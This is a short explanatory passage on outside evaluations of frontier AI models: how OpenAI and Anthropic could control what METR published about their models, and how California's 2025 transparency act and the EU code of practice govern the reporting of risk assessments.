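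Letting outside evaluators choose the tests reduces the developer's influence, but the developer may still control what the evaluators can publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of Anthropic's report. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions and that Anthropic removed nothing. In future agreements like the one with Anthropic, METR wants developers to be able to remove sensitive information but not block a whole review. Otherwise, the public might see only the reviews that developers are willing to release.

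California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office and must normally use independent evaluators. Neither set of rules specifies which score should count when two reasonable tests give different results.
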